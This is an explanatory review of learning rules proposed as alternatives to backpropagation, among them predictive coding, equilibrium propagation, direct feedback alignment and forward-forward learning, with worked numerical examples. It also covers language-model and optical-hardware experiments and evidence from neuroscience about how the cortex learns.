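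*On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (Rosenbaum, 2021) measured the mismatch in a five-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST. With more than 100 small settling steps, the updates came close to the gradient in the last two layers but differed substantially in the first two. The network still learned about as well as with backpropagation, so similar accuracy on MNIST is poor evidence of similar updates. On CIFAR-10, with a six-layer network of 4.6 million weights, the standard version failed to converge. Better tuning might have prevented this, since Pinchetti and colleagues successfully trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10.

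The earliest proof comes from Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*. Each layer in their model has a variance, and a larger variance makes that layer's errors count for less. If the output layer's variance is much larger than the others, the target barely disturbs the hidden activity, and the weight changes converge on backpropagation's, apart from an overall scale. In the two-weight network, multiplying the changes by the output variance restores the scale:

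| Output variance | Hidden error | Rescaled change in w₁ | Rescaled change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.451 | 0.307 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.477 | 0.301 |
| Backpropagation | – | 0.480 | 0.300 |

The hidden error shrinks as the match to backpropagation improves. Whittington and Bogacz acknowledge that the convergence is mainly of theoretical interest because the error neurons would be almost silent. A brain would have to detect an error signal of 0.005 amid its own noise.

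A small output error doesn't produce the same match, because both weight changes would still be only about three fifths of backpropagation's, as with partial clamping.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, extended the equivalence from layered networks to any computation made of differentiable steps without loops. They gave every step its own error unit and argued that each settled error equals the gradient at that point. The result depends on what *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review, calls the fixed prediction assumption. While the activities settle, every prediction has to keep its value from the forward pass. In the two-weight network, this works as follows:

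1. The forward pass gives a hidden activity of 0.5 and an output of 0.4. The network stores both as predictions.
2. The output error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 whatever the hidden unit does.
3. The hidden activity rises until its own error balances the signal from the output, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. It settles at 0.98, which is 0.48 above its prediction.
4. The change in w₁ is 0.48 × 1 = 0.48, and the change in w₂ is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

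These numbers match backpropagation's exactly. In the standard version, the rising hidden activity would improve the prediction of the output and shrink the output error, so the hidden unit would settle at 0.793. To match backpropagation, step 4 must also use the stored activity of 0.5, because the settled value of 0.98 would make the change in w₂ 0.588, nearly twice the gradient.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley tested the method on a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. Its accuracy was almost indistinguishable from backpropagation's on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs. They also trained two recurrent networks, one to classify names and one to predict the next character in Shakespeare, and again matched backpropagation. The networks were small, partly because the 100 to 200 settling steps made training take about a hundred times more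 computation.

Also in 2020, Song, Lukasiewicz and Xu, in *Can the Brain Do Backpropagation?*, obtained exact equality by letting the predictions vary but changing each weight at a set moment. With a settling step of 1, the two-weight network begins with an output error of 0.6 and a hidden activity of 0.5, so w₂ has to change immediately, by 0.30. One step later the hidden error is 0.48, and w₁ has to change then. After another step the hidden error would be 0.173, and the update to w₁ would no longer match backpropagation's. A deeper network needs a different moment for each layer. The paper also describes a version that switches between prediction and learning on its own. Salvatori, Song and colleagues (2021) extended the equivalence to other kinds of network in *Predictive Coding Can Do Exact Backpropagation on Any Neural Network*.

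### Rosenbaum's objection

Rosenbaum objects that the fixed prediction assumption turns predictive coding into backpropagation. With a settling step of 1, the method computes the exact gradient in as many rounds as the network has layers. Each layer's error stays at zero until the signal arrives, then jumps to backpropagation's value and stays there. Removing the calculations that only produce zeros leaves the ordinary backward pass. Any circuit that could run the method could also run backpropagation directly.

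The assumption also revives some of the original biological objections. The hidden neuron has to settle at 0.98 while the circuit stores its earlier value of 0.5, which is the same storage problem that backpropagation has. The output's error neuron must not respond to the hidden neuron's new activity, although the connection between them remains. The assumption also doesn't follow from the theory behind predictive coding. The usual derivation treats settling as a search for the most probable activities, and Rosenbaum points out that it doesn't produce fixed predictions.

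Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley offer a partial answer in which all the layers settle in parallel, so none has to wait for a backward sweep. This matters for a circuit without a central clock. But the circuit still has to store values from the forward pass, and errors still need several steps to cross a deep network.

If the errors equal gradients, neuroscientists should also expect error neurons to respond most to whatever affects the loss most. This differs from the common description of prediction errors as responses to surprise. Rosenbaum computed the errors in VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, for a photograph that the network correctly recognised as a triceratops. They were largest on the animal, the least surprising part of the picture given its label, because those pixels affected the loss most. Replacing a correct label with a wrong one made the errors much larger overall. The theory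 is therefore compatible both with neurons that respond to mismatches and with neurons that respond strongly when nothing unexpected has happened. This evidence comes from only a few examples in a network trained with backpropagation.

### A common explanation

Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models*, traced several of the proofs to one property of networks that settle. The total energy of such a network has two parts, an internal energy and the loss multiplied by a strength λ:

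E = I + λL

Before the target has any influence, the network settles where the internal energy I is flat and therefore exerts no force on the activities. When the loss is switched on, it is initially the only force, so the activities start to move along its gradient. As they move, the internal energy also begins to exert a force, and their motion follows the loss gradient less closely.

A learning rule can use this property by acting on the first movement in each layer, as the 2020 method with set moments does. It can instead let the network settle again, close enough to the first state that the displacement still reflects the gradient. Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues call this condition the infinitesimal inference limit. Weak feedback satisfies it in the 2017 model and in Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung's 2003 result on contrastive Hebbian learning, as does a weak nudge in equilibrium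 propagation.

In small networks, they found that the approximation error grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the two settled states. They also combined predictive coding with a weak nudge. With a nudge strength of 0.01, the weight updates of a four-layer network trained on MNIST kept a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the gradient, and the network learned almost exactly as it did with backpropagation. In the two-weight network, this nudge gives the same result as setting the output variance to 100.

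The explanation doesn't cover feedback alignment or target propagation, which Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues list among the methods that train deep networks without converging to backpropagation. It also doesn't cover predictive coding when the target has its full effect.

### Prospective configuration

Several of the researchers who proved these equivalences later argued that matching backpropagation was the wrong goal. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) call the required conditions unnatural, because the target must have an infinitely small effect or act for an infinitely short time. Without these constraints, the activities first move to roughly the values they should have after learning, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent. They call this principle prospective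 configuration.

In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should lower its expectation of the sound without changing its expectation of the smell. Suppose one hidden unit serves both expectations, the input and all three weights are 1, and the targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

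Backpropagation finds an error only in the sound. It lowers the sound weight and the shared input weight, and the smell suffers as a side effect. In predictive coding, the hidden activity first settles from 1 to 0.667. The smell output would now be too low, so a positive error appears there and strengthens the smell weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update gives:

| Method | Sound (target 0) | Smell (target 1) | Target alignment |
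|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| Backpropagation | 0.810 | 0.900 | 0.88 |
| Predictive coding | 0.924 | 0.988 | 0.99 |

Target alignment is the cosine between the change in the outputs and the direction from the old outputs to the target. In this step, predictive coding makes less progress on the sound output than backpropagation, but it worsens the smell output much less per unit of progress. Song and colleagues found the same advantage in larger random networks, where backpropagation's alignment fell as they added layers.

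They then compared the methods on tasks chosen to resemble situations animals face, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Predictive coding learned faster in a 15-layer image classifier. On small image tasks, it did better when the weights changed after every example, when examples were few, when the meaning of the outputs kept changing, and when the network alternated between two sets of five clothing categories. It also did better with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on three standard reinforcement learning tasks.

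Many of these comparisons used test error averaged over training, which rewards fast learning as well as a good final result. This may partly explain why depth looks like an advantage here but a severe handicap in the benchmark by Pinchetti and colleagues. None of the tests approached the size of ImageNet.

Song and colleagues also fitted data from people and rats. In one experiment, people learned to compensate for a push in one direction when the background was blue and in the other direction when it was red. They then felt the "blue" push against a red background, and their later behaviour on blue trials changed too. In a predictive coding network, the push reactivated the hidden unit for the blue context, so its weights could change. Backpropagation did not change that unit's outgoing weights because the red background had not activated it. The main simulations used tiny networks with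 a hidden unit assigned to each context, but larger, fully connected networks reproduced the result. This is evidence that feedback changes activity before learning in people, though other models with that property can also explain it, including the Bayesian ones that earlier researchers fitted to the data.

The two kinds of learning are ends of a continuum. Song and colleagues note that if a network changes its weights while it settles, it follows backpropagation at first and then moves towards prospective configuration. The cortical model of Max and colleagues has an adjustable nudging strength, and its learning resembles backpropagation when nudging is weak and is based on targets when nudging is strong.

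### Predictive coding as a trust-region method

*Understanding Predictive Coding as an Adaptive Trust-Region Method* (2023) and Innocenti's later thesis give a mathematical reason why departing from the gradient might help. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, but the slope changes as the weights move. A trust-region method limits each step to a neighbourhood where its estimate of the loss is reliable. Second-order versions also use the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes.

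The settled hidden activity in the two-weight network shows the connection. The slope of the loss with respect to the hidden activity is −0.48, and its curvature is 0.8² = 0.64. Three ways of choosing a step for the hidden activity give different answers:

- following the gradient: 0.48
- Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature: 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75
- predictive coding: 0.48 / (1 + 0.64) = 0.293

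Newton's step would take the hidden activity to 1.25, where the output is correct. Predictive coding also divides by the curvature, but adds 1 to it first. The added 1 comes from the hidden unit's own prediction error and keeps the activity near its forward-pass value. The network never computes the curvature explicitly, because settling has the same effect as this division.

The thesis also shows that predictive coding can help fully connected networks escape from regions where gradients vanish. In a chain of three weights, each 0.1, with an input and target of 1, backpropagation changes every weight by about 0.010, because each gradient contains the product of the other two weights. Predictive coding changes them by 0.010, 0.011 and 0.109, from first to last. The last weight changes more because settling raises the last hidden activity from 0.01 to 0.11.

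Innocenti writes that the reported advantages of predictive coding, including faster training, "have not been consistently observed", and the strongest theorems supporting them apply to linear networks. The thesis also proves that μPC, its method for training networks of more than 100 layers, converges to backpropagation in a certain limit. In that limit, μPC would lose any advantage that comes from updates that differ from the gradient.

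### The claim that the two are one algorithm

In *Predictive Coding Has Been Unified With Backpropagation*, a 2021 post on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, lsusr wrote that the 2020 result on arbitrary computation graphs "permanently fuses artificial intelligence and neuroscience into a single mathematical field". Scott Alexander brought the post to a wider audience in *Unifying Predictive Coding With Backpropagation*. He took the research only as some evidence that brains and artificial networks are more alike than people had thought, and noted that the two fields remain very different in practice.

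In predictive coding, errors travel backward through separate connections. Alexander's summary mistakenly says that predictive coding approximates backpropagation without needing to send information backward, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, doubted the argument from this result to the brain, because only a particular version of predictive coding matches backpropagation and it is far from settled that the brain uses predictive coding at all. Beren Millidge, the lead author of the 2020 proof, was also more cautious than the post, pointing out that predictive coding has its own weight transport problem and needs an implausibly exact pairing of neurons with error neurons. Even a brain that could compute backpropagation's gradients might use them as one component of a more powerful algorithm.

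The critics were right about the mathematics, since the 2020 result holds only when the predictions are held fixed. Later work by Millidge and others on prospective configuration depends on the two algorithms being different.

### The cost of a close match

The more closely a rule approximates backpropagation, the less of an alternative it is. If two rules make identical weight changes, then the same starting weights and the same data produce the same trained network. The rules can differ only in how the brain or the hardware computes those changes, which still matters to neuroscientists and chip designers.

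A rule that departs from backpropagation can produce a different network, which may be better or worse, but backpropagation's success on large models is then no longer evidence that the rule will scale. So far, the best results on deep networks have mostly come from rules that stay close to backpropagation, such as the weak nudge of Kerjan and colleagues, the forward update of Qi and colleagues, and ePC.

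However, this comparison favours rules that imitate backpropagation, because researchers developed the standard network designs, starting weights and training schedules for it. A rule that learns differently may need different ones to do well.

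## Language models, training cost and hardware

Most of the results so far come from image classification, but the most capable AI systems are language models. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50.

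Researchers have trained several language models with alternatives to backpropagation, mostly with direct feedback alignment (DFA). These models are small or were trained on little text, and the DFA models generally learned less well than models trained with backpropagation. Training with the alternative rules also tends to take longer on ordinary chips, although special hardware might change that.

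### Transformers trained with direct feedback alignment

An early example is a six-layer transformer from *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* (Launay, Poli and colleagues, 2020). It had about 19 million weights, excluding the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token), and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia.

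In one version, DFA delivered the output error to the end of each of the six transformer blocks, and backpropagation carried it through the block. This version reached a perplexity of 52.0, against 29.8 for ordinary backpropagation. In the other version, DFA also delivered the error to the layers inside each block, and the perplexity rose to 93.3. A shallow baseline stayed above 400, so DFA trained the hidden layers, but the network did worse when it relied less on backpropagation. Even the second version used backpropagation for the embeddings and for part of the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens.

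A comparison at one size can't show whether the gap would shrink or grow in larger models. To find out, Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, trained transformers with 57 million to 509 million weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, tuning DFA and backpropagation separately. In the DFA models, DFA again delivered the error once per block, and backpropagation still trained the inside of each block and all of the last one.

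For each method, they took the lowest loss reached with each amount of computation C and fitted a curve in which loss is proportional to C^α. A more negative α means extra computation reduces the loss more. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the fitted values of α.

| Training method | α | Fall in loss from 10 times the computation | Extra computation for a 10% lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
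| Backpropagation | −0.071 | 15% | 4.4 times |
| DFA | −0.040 | 9% | 14 times |
| Top layer only | −0.019 | 4% | about 260 times |

The gap between DFA and backpropagation therefore grew with scale. DFA saves computation by removing most of the backward pass for the errors, which takes about a third of the computation in a normal training step. The forward pass and the calculation of the weight changes take about a third each. Filipovich and colleagues credited DFA with the full saving, although backpropagation inside the blocks uses up some of it. Even when they more generously assumed that DFA needs only a third of backpropagation's computation, it never reached a lower loss than backpropagation for the same amount of computation.

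All four researchers worked at LightOn, a company that makes optical processors suited to DFA, so this result went against their employer's interest. The result applies only to DFA and to one kind of transformer. They didn't search thoroughly for the best learning-rate schedules, though they thought the gap was too large for this to matter.

### A billion weights and a laser

The largest of these language models has 1.07 billion weights, and part of its training signal came from a beam of light. In DFA, the main extra calculation is to multiply the output error by a fixed random matrix. Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, did this multiplication optically:

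1. The computer rounds each number in the error to −1, 0 or 1 and displays the result on an array of tiny mirrors.
2. A laser beam reflects off the mirrors and passes through a material that scatters light at random.
3. A camera records the resulting pattern, and the computer works out the product from several such recordings.

The scattering material serves as the random matrix. Its entries don't need to be known, because DFA works with any fixed random matrix. Backpropagation couldn't use this device, because its backward weights have to match the forward ones. The material has to stay stable, and over 20 hours its response to the same input kept a correlation of about 0.97 with the original response.

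Only about 330 million of the weights received the optical signal directly. Backpropagation trained the output layer and the last of the 40 transformer blocks with the exact gradient. It also carried the optical signal from the end of each other block to its beginning, and from the first block to the embeddings.

The model had about 900 weights for every token of its training data, which was 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue. It could process only 24 tokens at a time. Its output was formatted like a script, but the lines had little logical connection. With settings chosen for optical training, backpropagation and ordinary DFA reached similar training losses, and the optical version learned more slowly. Backpropagation did better with settings chosen for it.

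The optical version had the lowest loss of the three on unseen text, because the other two had begun to memorise the small dataset. Its advantage probably reflects slower learning more than a better rule. The experiment shows that the equipment can help train a very large network, but provides little evidence about how good DFA-trained language models can be.

All three studies compared DFA with a network that had most of its layers untrained, and DFA did better each time. DFA did not beat this baseline in the small image networks that Hao and colleagues tested.

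### A predictive coding transformer

Until recently, predictive coding had handled text only on a small scale, such as predicting the next character in Shakespeare. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, trained a predictive coding transformer on two larger collections of text. Their network has a single transformer block whose output feeds back into its input. The activities circulate until they settle, so the network gets its depth from reusing the same weights. Errors then cross only a few layers, which avoids much of the fading that affects deep predictive coding networks.

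The loop settles reliably if every step in it is a contraction, meaning that the step brings any two different activity patterns closer together. Salvatori and Forasassi proved that, under this condition, the network has only one settled state and equilibrium propagation approaches the gradient of the loss at that state. They limited the size of the language model's weight matrices to keep the model close to this condition.

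The model has 8.7 million weights and was trained on 48.1 million tokens. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, it reached a perplexity of 12.96, compared with 13.33 for the same network trained with an exact gradient, calculated by solving an equation at the settled state. On WikiText-103, the perplexities were 110.83 and 112.59, respectively. The two methods are effectively tied, since the difference on TinyStories is smaller than the variation between training runs.

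However, the baseline is not an ordinary transformer, so the result shows only that predictive coding can find good gradients for a looped network, not that a looped network can compete with the transformers now in use. The perplexity on WikiText-103 is far above the 29.8 that Launay and colleagues got with backpropagation, although their network was larger and the two models divided text into tokens differently.

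The nudged state was also hard to compute, because letting the activities settle in the usual way was too slow. The computer instead estimated the state from the curvature of the energy, which took 150 iterations per estimate on TinyStories and 400 on WikiText-103. A physical circuit would have to reach that state by itself.

| Source | Weights | Training text | Perplexity | Perplexity of the baseline | Parts trained by backpropagation |
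|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launay and colleagues | 19 million plus embeddings | WikiText-103 | 52.0 | 29.8 | inside of each block, embeddings |
| Filipovich and colleagues | 57–509 million | 30 billion tokens | compared by loss | compared by loss | inside of each block, all of the last block |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.07 billion | 1.2 million tokens | compared by loss | compared by loss | inside of each block, all of the last block, output layer |
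| Salvatori and Forasassi | 8.7 million | 48.1 million tokens | 110.83 (WikiText-103) | 112.59 | none |

Equilibrium propagation has also trained a transformer-like network that settles to a minimum of an energy function. The network, described in the 2026 workshop paper *Training a Convergent Energy Transformer with Equilibrium Propagation*, fills in missing parts of images, so it isn't a language model. The original energy transformer took only a few steps towards lower energy, so the researchers had to redesign it to make it settle fully.

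These models are far from current practice. The predictive coding transformer was trained on fewer than 50 million tokens, while Innocenti describes large language models as "trained on trillions of tokens".

### Time and memory

Rules that need a network to settle are slow on ordinary computers, because each round of settling takes about as much computation as a pass through the network. The predictive coding experiments by Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley in 2020 took about a hundred times more computation than backpropagation. Goemaere and colleagues later made settling more than a hundred times faster in a deep linear network, but their method runs a full backward pass in every round.

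Kerjan and colleagues reduced training time without doing this. On ImageNet, their centred version of equilibrium propagation took 12 times as long as backpropagation, and the version with a random pull or push took about 7 times as long. A Hopfield network would also have to settle in the free phase, for which a predictive coding network needs only a forward pass.

Forward-forward learning needs no settling. Its main practical appeal is lower memory use, because a layer can discard its activity as soon as it has changed its weights. Chen tested whether this helps on a graphics processor with 8 GB of memory. The comparison let backpropagation use gradient accumulation, a standard technique that processes a batch of images in small groups and adds up their gradients before changing the weights.

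| Method | Memory | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-forward (DTG-FF) | 7.90 GB | 138 |
| Backpropagation with gradient accumulation | 4.18 GB | 157 |

Forward-forward learning used nearly twice as much memory as backpropagation and was 12% slower. Chen concluded that saving memory does not justify the method at this scale. Forward-forward learning could still have an advantage in much deeper networks, where backpropagation would have to store more activations.

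DFA's attraction is that all the layers can compute their weight changes at the same time. Lin and colleagues estimated how much time this would save in the backward part of a training step:

| Method | AlexNet | ResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2.34 ms | 3.45 ms |
| Nonlinear DFA | 0.92 ms | 0.78 ms |
| Plain DFA | 0.25 ms | 0.24 ms |

The DFA figures count only the slowest layer's time, so they assume enough processors to run every layer at once. They also leave out the forward pass, which DFA does not change. If the forward pass takes half as long as the backward part, as the usual estimates of computation imply, nonlinear DFA would roughly halve the time for a whole training step on ResNet-32. But accuracy on CIFAR-10 would fall by 7 to 11 points, depending on how finely DFA divides the network.

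Large training runs may have less to gain. Filipovich and colleagues note that the best systems already use about half of their processors' theoretical speed, so removing every delay caused by backpropagation could at most double the speed.

### Learning in physical circuits

Digital chips keep weights in memory and move them to a processor for each calculation. *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* (2026), a review, identifies this movement of data as the main use of energy in training. An analog circuit can avoid moving weights by storing each one as a physical property of the component that uses it.

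In a resistor network, the weights are conductances, which measure how easily current flows through each resistor. The current through a resistor is its conductance times the voltage across it, and currents that meet at a wire add up. The circuit therefore computes weighted sums without a processor. Its voltages also settle at the values that minimize the power the network loses as heat, so half of that power can serve as the energy function in equilibrium propagation.

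The smallest example has two resistors in series. The first, with a conductance of 0.4, connects a 1-volt input to the output. The second, with a conductance of 0.6, connects the output to ground. The output settles at 0.4 volts, below an example target of 0.5 volts. Nudging feeds a small current into the output, proportional to the gap between the output voltage and the target. With a nudging strength β of 0.1, the output rises to 0.409 volts.

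The slope of the energy with respect to a conductance is half the squared voltage across that resistor. The estimated gradient is therefore the change in the squared voltage, divided by 2β:

| Resistor | Free voltage | Nudged voltage | Estimated gradient | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to output | 0.600 | 0.591 | −0.054 | −0.060 |
| Output to ground | 0.400 | 0.409 | +0.037 | +0.040 |

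The first conductance should rise and the second should fall, bringing the output closer to 0.5. Updating each resistor requires only its own two voltages. The method also doesn't require an accurate description of the circuit. If a resistor's conductance differs from its specification, the measured voltages reflect the difference, whereas backpropagation in a computer model would give the gradient for a slightly different circuit.

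A practical chip would need resistors with adjustable conductances. Memristors are a leading candidate because a voltage pulse can change their conductance and they keep the new value. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) argues that memristors are well suited to equilibrium propagation, since the same circuit dynamics can produce both the network's answer and the learning signal.

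Researchers have built several devices that learn by equilibrium propagation or close variants of it. Kerjan and colleagues list networks of resistors, memristors and elastic materials, as well as an experiment on a D-Wave machine, a commercial device that searches for low-energy states. They describe all of these as very small in scale. Equilibrium propagation has also worked on a large dataset, ImageNet, but with a different kind of network that may not be practical to build. Kerjan and colleagues suspect that physical networks are hard to scale more because of limits on what they can compute than because of the learning rule.

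Neuromorphic chips, which communicate through spikes as neurons do, are another option. *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* projects that a spiking version of equilibrium propagation could use several orders of magnitude less energy than graphics processors, but no one measured this on a working system. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* adds that such chips suit sparse, spike-based computation but do not solve credit assignment. The spiking networks that scale best still learn by a form of backpropagation, which replaces the spike's undefined slope with the slope of a smooth curve.

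Optical hardware has reached by far the largest size. The device used by Wang and colleagues takes about a million inputs and produces about two million outputs. At full size, it performs the equivalent of 1,500 trillion operations per second using less than 30 watts. But the language model needed matrices of only about 2,000 by 2,000, and at that size the device performed 6 billion operations per second, about 250,000 times fewer. Training took about 20 hours, while backpropagation on a graphics processor took about 2 hours.

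Optical training did better on very large, fully connected networks. With 96 layers of 3,080 units, it took 13.09 milliseconds per example, against 13.39 for backpropagation. In a network with 100 layers of 4,200 units, the energy per example was:

- backpropagation: 26.1 joules
- DFA on a graphics processor: 21.6 joules
- optical DFA: 19.6 joules

About two thirds of the saving came from DFA itself and the rest from the optical device. The device drew only 27 watts, but the computer attached to it drew 474 watts during training because it still ran the forward pass and updated the weights. These measurements cover a fixed number of training steps, so the saving could disappear if DFA needs more steps to reach the same loss.

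### Worse rules or unsuitable chips

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, an August 2026 survey of how different kinds of neural networks learn, found that the largest systems still depend on backpropagation or on methods closely derived from gradients and error propagation. Other learning rules may be worse, or backpropagation may have won what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery", in which an algorithm wins because it suits the available machines.

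The second explanation is partly true. Graphics processors are fastest at large, regular matrix calculations, which make up most of backpropagation. According to the survey, they handle sparse local updates less efficiently. Software has also favored backpropagation. When Launay and colleagues trained their transformer with standard settings, perplexity was 95.0 with DFA and 34.4 with backpropagation. Better settings reduced these to 52.0 and 29.8, closing almost half of the gap in loss.

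But slow hardware can explain only why a rule takes more time or energy, not why a network learns less from the same data. The two explanations therefore apply to different rules.

The evidence suggests that DFA is a worse learning rule than backpropagation for transformers. Filipovich and colleagues assumed hardware that made most of DFA's calculations free, and backpropagation still performed better. A cheaper chip for DFA couldn't make up the difference indefinitely. On their curves, each further 10% reduction in loss takes 14 times more computation with DFA and 4.4 times more with backpropagation, so the chip's cost advantage would have to triple each time. Forward-forward learning also falls well behind backpropagation on ImageNet, for reasons unrelated to speed.

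Equilibrium propagation is a better candidate for the hardware explanation. On ImageNet, it nearly matched backpropagation after the same number of passes through the data, and its main disadvantage was how long it took to settle. A circuit that settled quickly could remove that disadvantage, if someone could build one for a network that performs well.

Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing scaling curves, as Filipovich and colleagues did for DFA. For equilibrium propagation, they could train settling networks of several sizes, perhaps from 10 million to 1 billion weights, with both equilibrium propagation and an exact gradient. They would use the same text throughout and tune each method separately. They would also need an ordinary transformer trained with backpropagation, because a settling network might be a worse language model however it is trained.

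Plotting loss against the number of training tokens would show how well each learning rule works, regardless of the chip. If the curves for backpropagation and an alternative stayed close as the networks grew, the rules would differ only in speed and energy use, which better hardware could improve. If the curves moved apart, the cause would be the rule itself. The predictive coding transformer was trained at only one size and on one amount of text, which isn't enough to tell which outcome is right. Adding more points would be slow on today's chips. If settling slowed a transformer as much as it slowed the ImageNet network, each point on the equilibrium propagation curve would take 12 times as long as the matching point for backpropagation.

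## What the brain's learning rule implies for AI

Some sceptics argue that current AI cannot reach general intelligence because it doesn't learn the way brains do. Their argument has four steps:

1. The brain does not learn by backpropagation.
2. The brain learns better than AI systems do, or from less data.
3. The brain's learning rule is the reason.
4. AI systems trained by backpropagation therefore lack something that general intelligence requires.

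*Brains and backprop*, a 2018 LessWrong post, asks whether human-level AI needs new learning algorithms or just better engineering, and proposes that neuroscience could settle the question. The brain uses about as much power as a laptop and learns from far fewer examples than it has connections. If it does this without backpropagation, evolution has found a remarkable algorithm that AI researchers have missed, and human-level AI is probably far off. If it uses backpropagation, evolution and engineers have reached the same solution, and human-level AI is probably closer.

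The author also argued that backpropagation's absence from the brain counts against it only if evolution could have produced it and settled on something else. Similarly, the fact that humans have legs instead of wheels doesn't show that wheels are a bad way to travel, because evolution probably couldn't have produced a separate wheel and axle.

This condition weakens the sceptical argument. People usually doubt that the brain uses backpropagation because neurons could hardly carry it out. The more convincing that reason is, the less we can learn from the brain about whether backpropagation is a good algorithm.

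One commenter replied that the important question is whether the brain uses gradient descent. Computing a gradient amounts to solving a system of linear equations, and backpropagation is only one way to solve it. A system whose parts all work at once might do better with another method. If the brain uses gradient descent but computes the gradient differently, AI researchers already have the central idea.

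### Teaching signals in mouse cortex

Neuroscientists long doubted that a brain could send each neuron its own teaching signal. MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* explains that this was hard to test because scientists don't normally know how a particular neuron contributes to behaviour and therefore can't tell what its teaching signal should be.

Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues got around this problem in a 2026 Nature study. They used a brain-computer interface, in which the experimenters decide how the recorded activity of chosen neurons controls a device. They gave two groups of neurons in mice opposite roles in controlling the device. The two groups then received opposing error signals at their dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive input. When the researchers inhibited these signals, the mice failed to learn.

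Backpropagation produces opposing signals in the same situation. If the two-weight network had two hidden units, with outgoing weights of 0.8 and −0.8, an output error of −0.6 would reach the first as −0.48 and the second as +0.48. A single broadcast signal, such as a burst of dopamine, could not send the two units opposite signals. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the view that the cortex learns only from plain Hebbian rules and a shared reward.

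It is much weaker evidence for backpropagation in particular, because predictive coding, target propagation and feedback alignment also give each neuron its own signal. The chosen neurons also controlled the device directly, which makes them comparable to a network's output layer, where credit assignment is easiest. Getting useful signals to neurons several steps away from the behaviour is harder. Some of the dendritic activity after an error could also reflect the animal preparing a correction.

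### Learning from changes over time

O'Reilly (2026) argues in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* that the cortex approximates backpropagation without a separate error signal. In O'Reilly's temporal derivative model, the same neurons first represent a prediction and then the outcome. The change in a neuron's activity between the two is its error. Equilibrium propagation also compares two states of one network, and O'Reilly counts it as a related derivation.

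The theory assigns a central role to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the visual cortex:

1. Many ordinary connections from higher cortical areas produce a prediction in the pulvinar.
2. A few very strong connections from lower areas fire in bursts, roughly every 100 to 200 milliseconds, and impose the actual outcome.
3. The pulvinar sends both states back to the cortex, one after the other.
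4. Two-way connections within the cortex spread the change to other areas, and each synapse adjusts to the change in activity that reaches it.

The cycle takes about 200 milliseconds. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes could let a synapse measure the change. One tracks recent activity quickly and strengthens the synapse, while the other tracks it slowly and weakens the synapse. If activity rises, the fast enzyme has the larger effect and the synapse gets stronger.

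Jang and colleagues tested this prediction in 2026 on pairs of connected neurons in brain tissue. They drove both neurons at 25 or 50 spikes per second for 100 milliseconds, then at 25 or 50 for another 100, and repeated the pattern ten times. The table compares their results with the predictions of two rules. The plain Hebbian rule depends on the average product of the two firing rates, while the contrastive Hebbian rule subtracts the earlier product from the later one.

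| Firing rates | Average product | Later minus earlier product | Observed change in the synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 25 | 625 | 0 | none |
| 25, then 50 | 1,562.5 | +1,875 | stronger |
| 50, then 25 | 1,562.5 | −1,875 | weaker |
| 50, then 50 | 2,500 | 0 | none |

The contrastive rule predicts all four results. The plain Hebbian rule predicts the most strengthening when both neurons fire at 50 throughout, but the synapse didn't change in that case. The Hebbian rule also can't distinguish the rising pattern from the falling one, because the total activity is the same.

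This result shows that synapses can respond to changes in activity in the way the theory requires. But the experimenters controlled the activity of both neurons, so it doesn't show that such changes carry error signals in a living brain.

O'Reilly concludes that no other theory explains cortical learning at the levels of mathematics, circuits and chemistry. This conclusion depends partly on one of the paper's criteria, which assumes that the brain must approximate an algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence. O'Reilly takes backpropagation to be the only such algorithm, largely because of its success in AI. The paper therefore isn't independent evidence that brains and AI systems learn alike.

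O'Reilly's objections to rival theories are more useful. Theories with explicit error neurons must keep predictions, outcomes and errors in separate pathways, and O'Reilly sees no significant evidence of such separation in the densely interconnected cortex. In standard predictive coding, only errors travel up to higher areas, yet neurons there clearly represent what an animal is seeing. O'Reilly objects to Hebbian theories because there is no known way to train a deep network with a rule based on local correlations. The textbook form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity also came from isolated pairs of spikes and doesn't hold for denser, more realistic activity.

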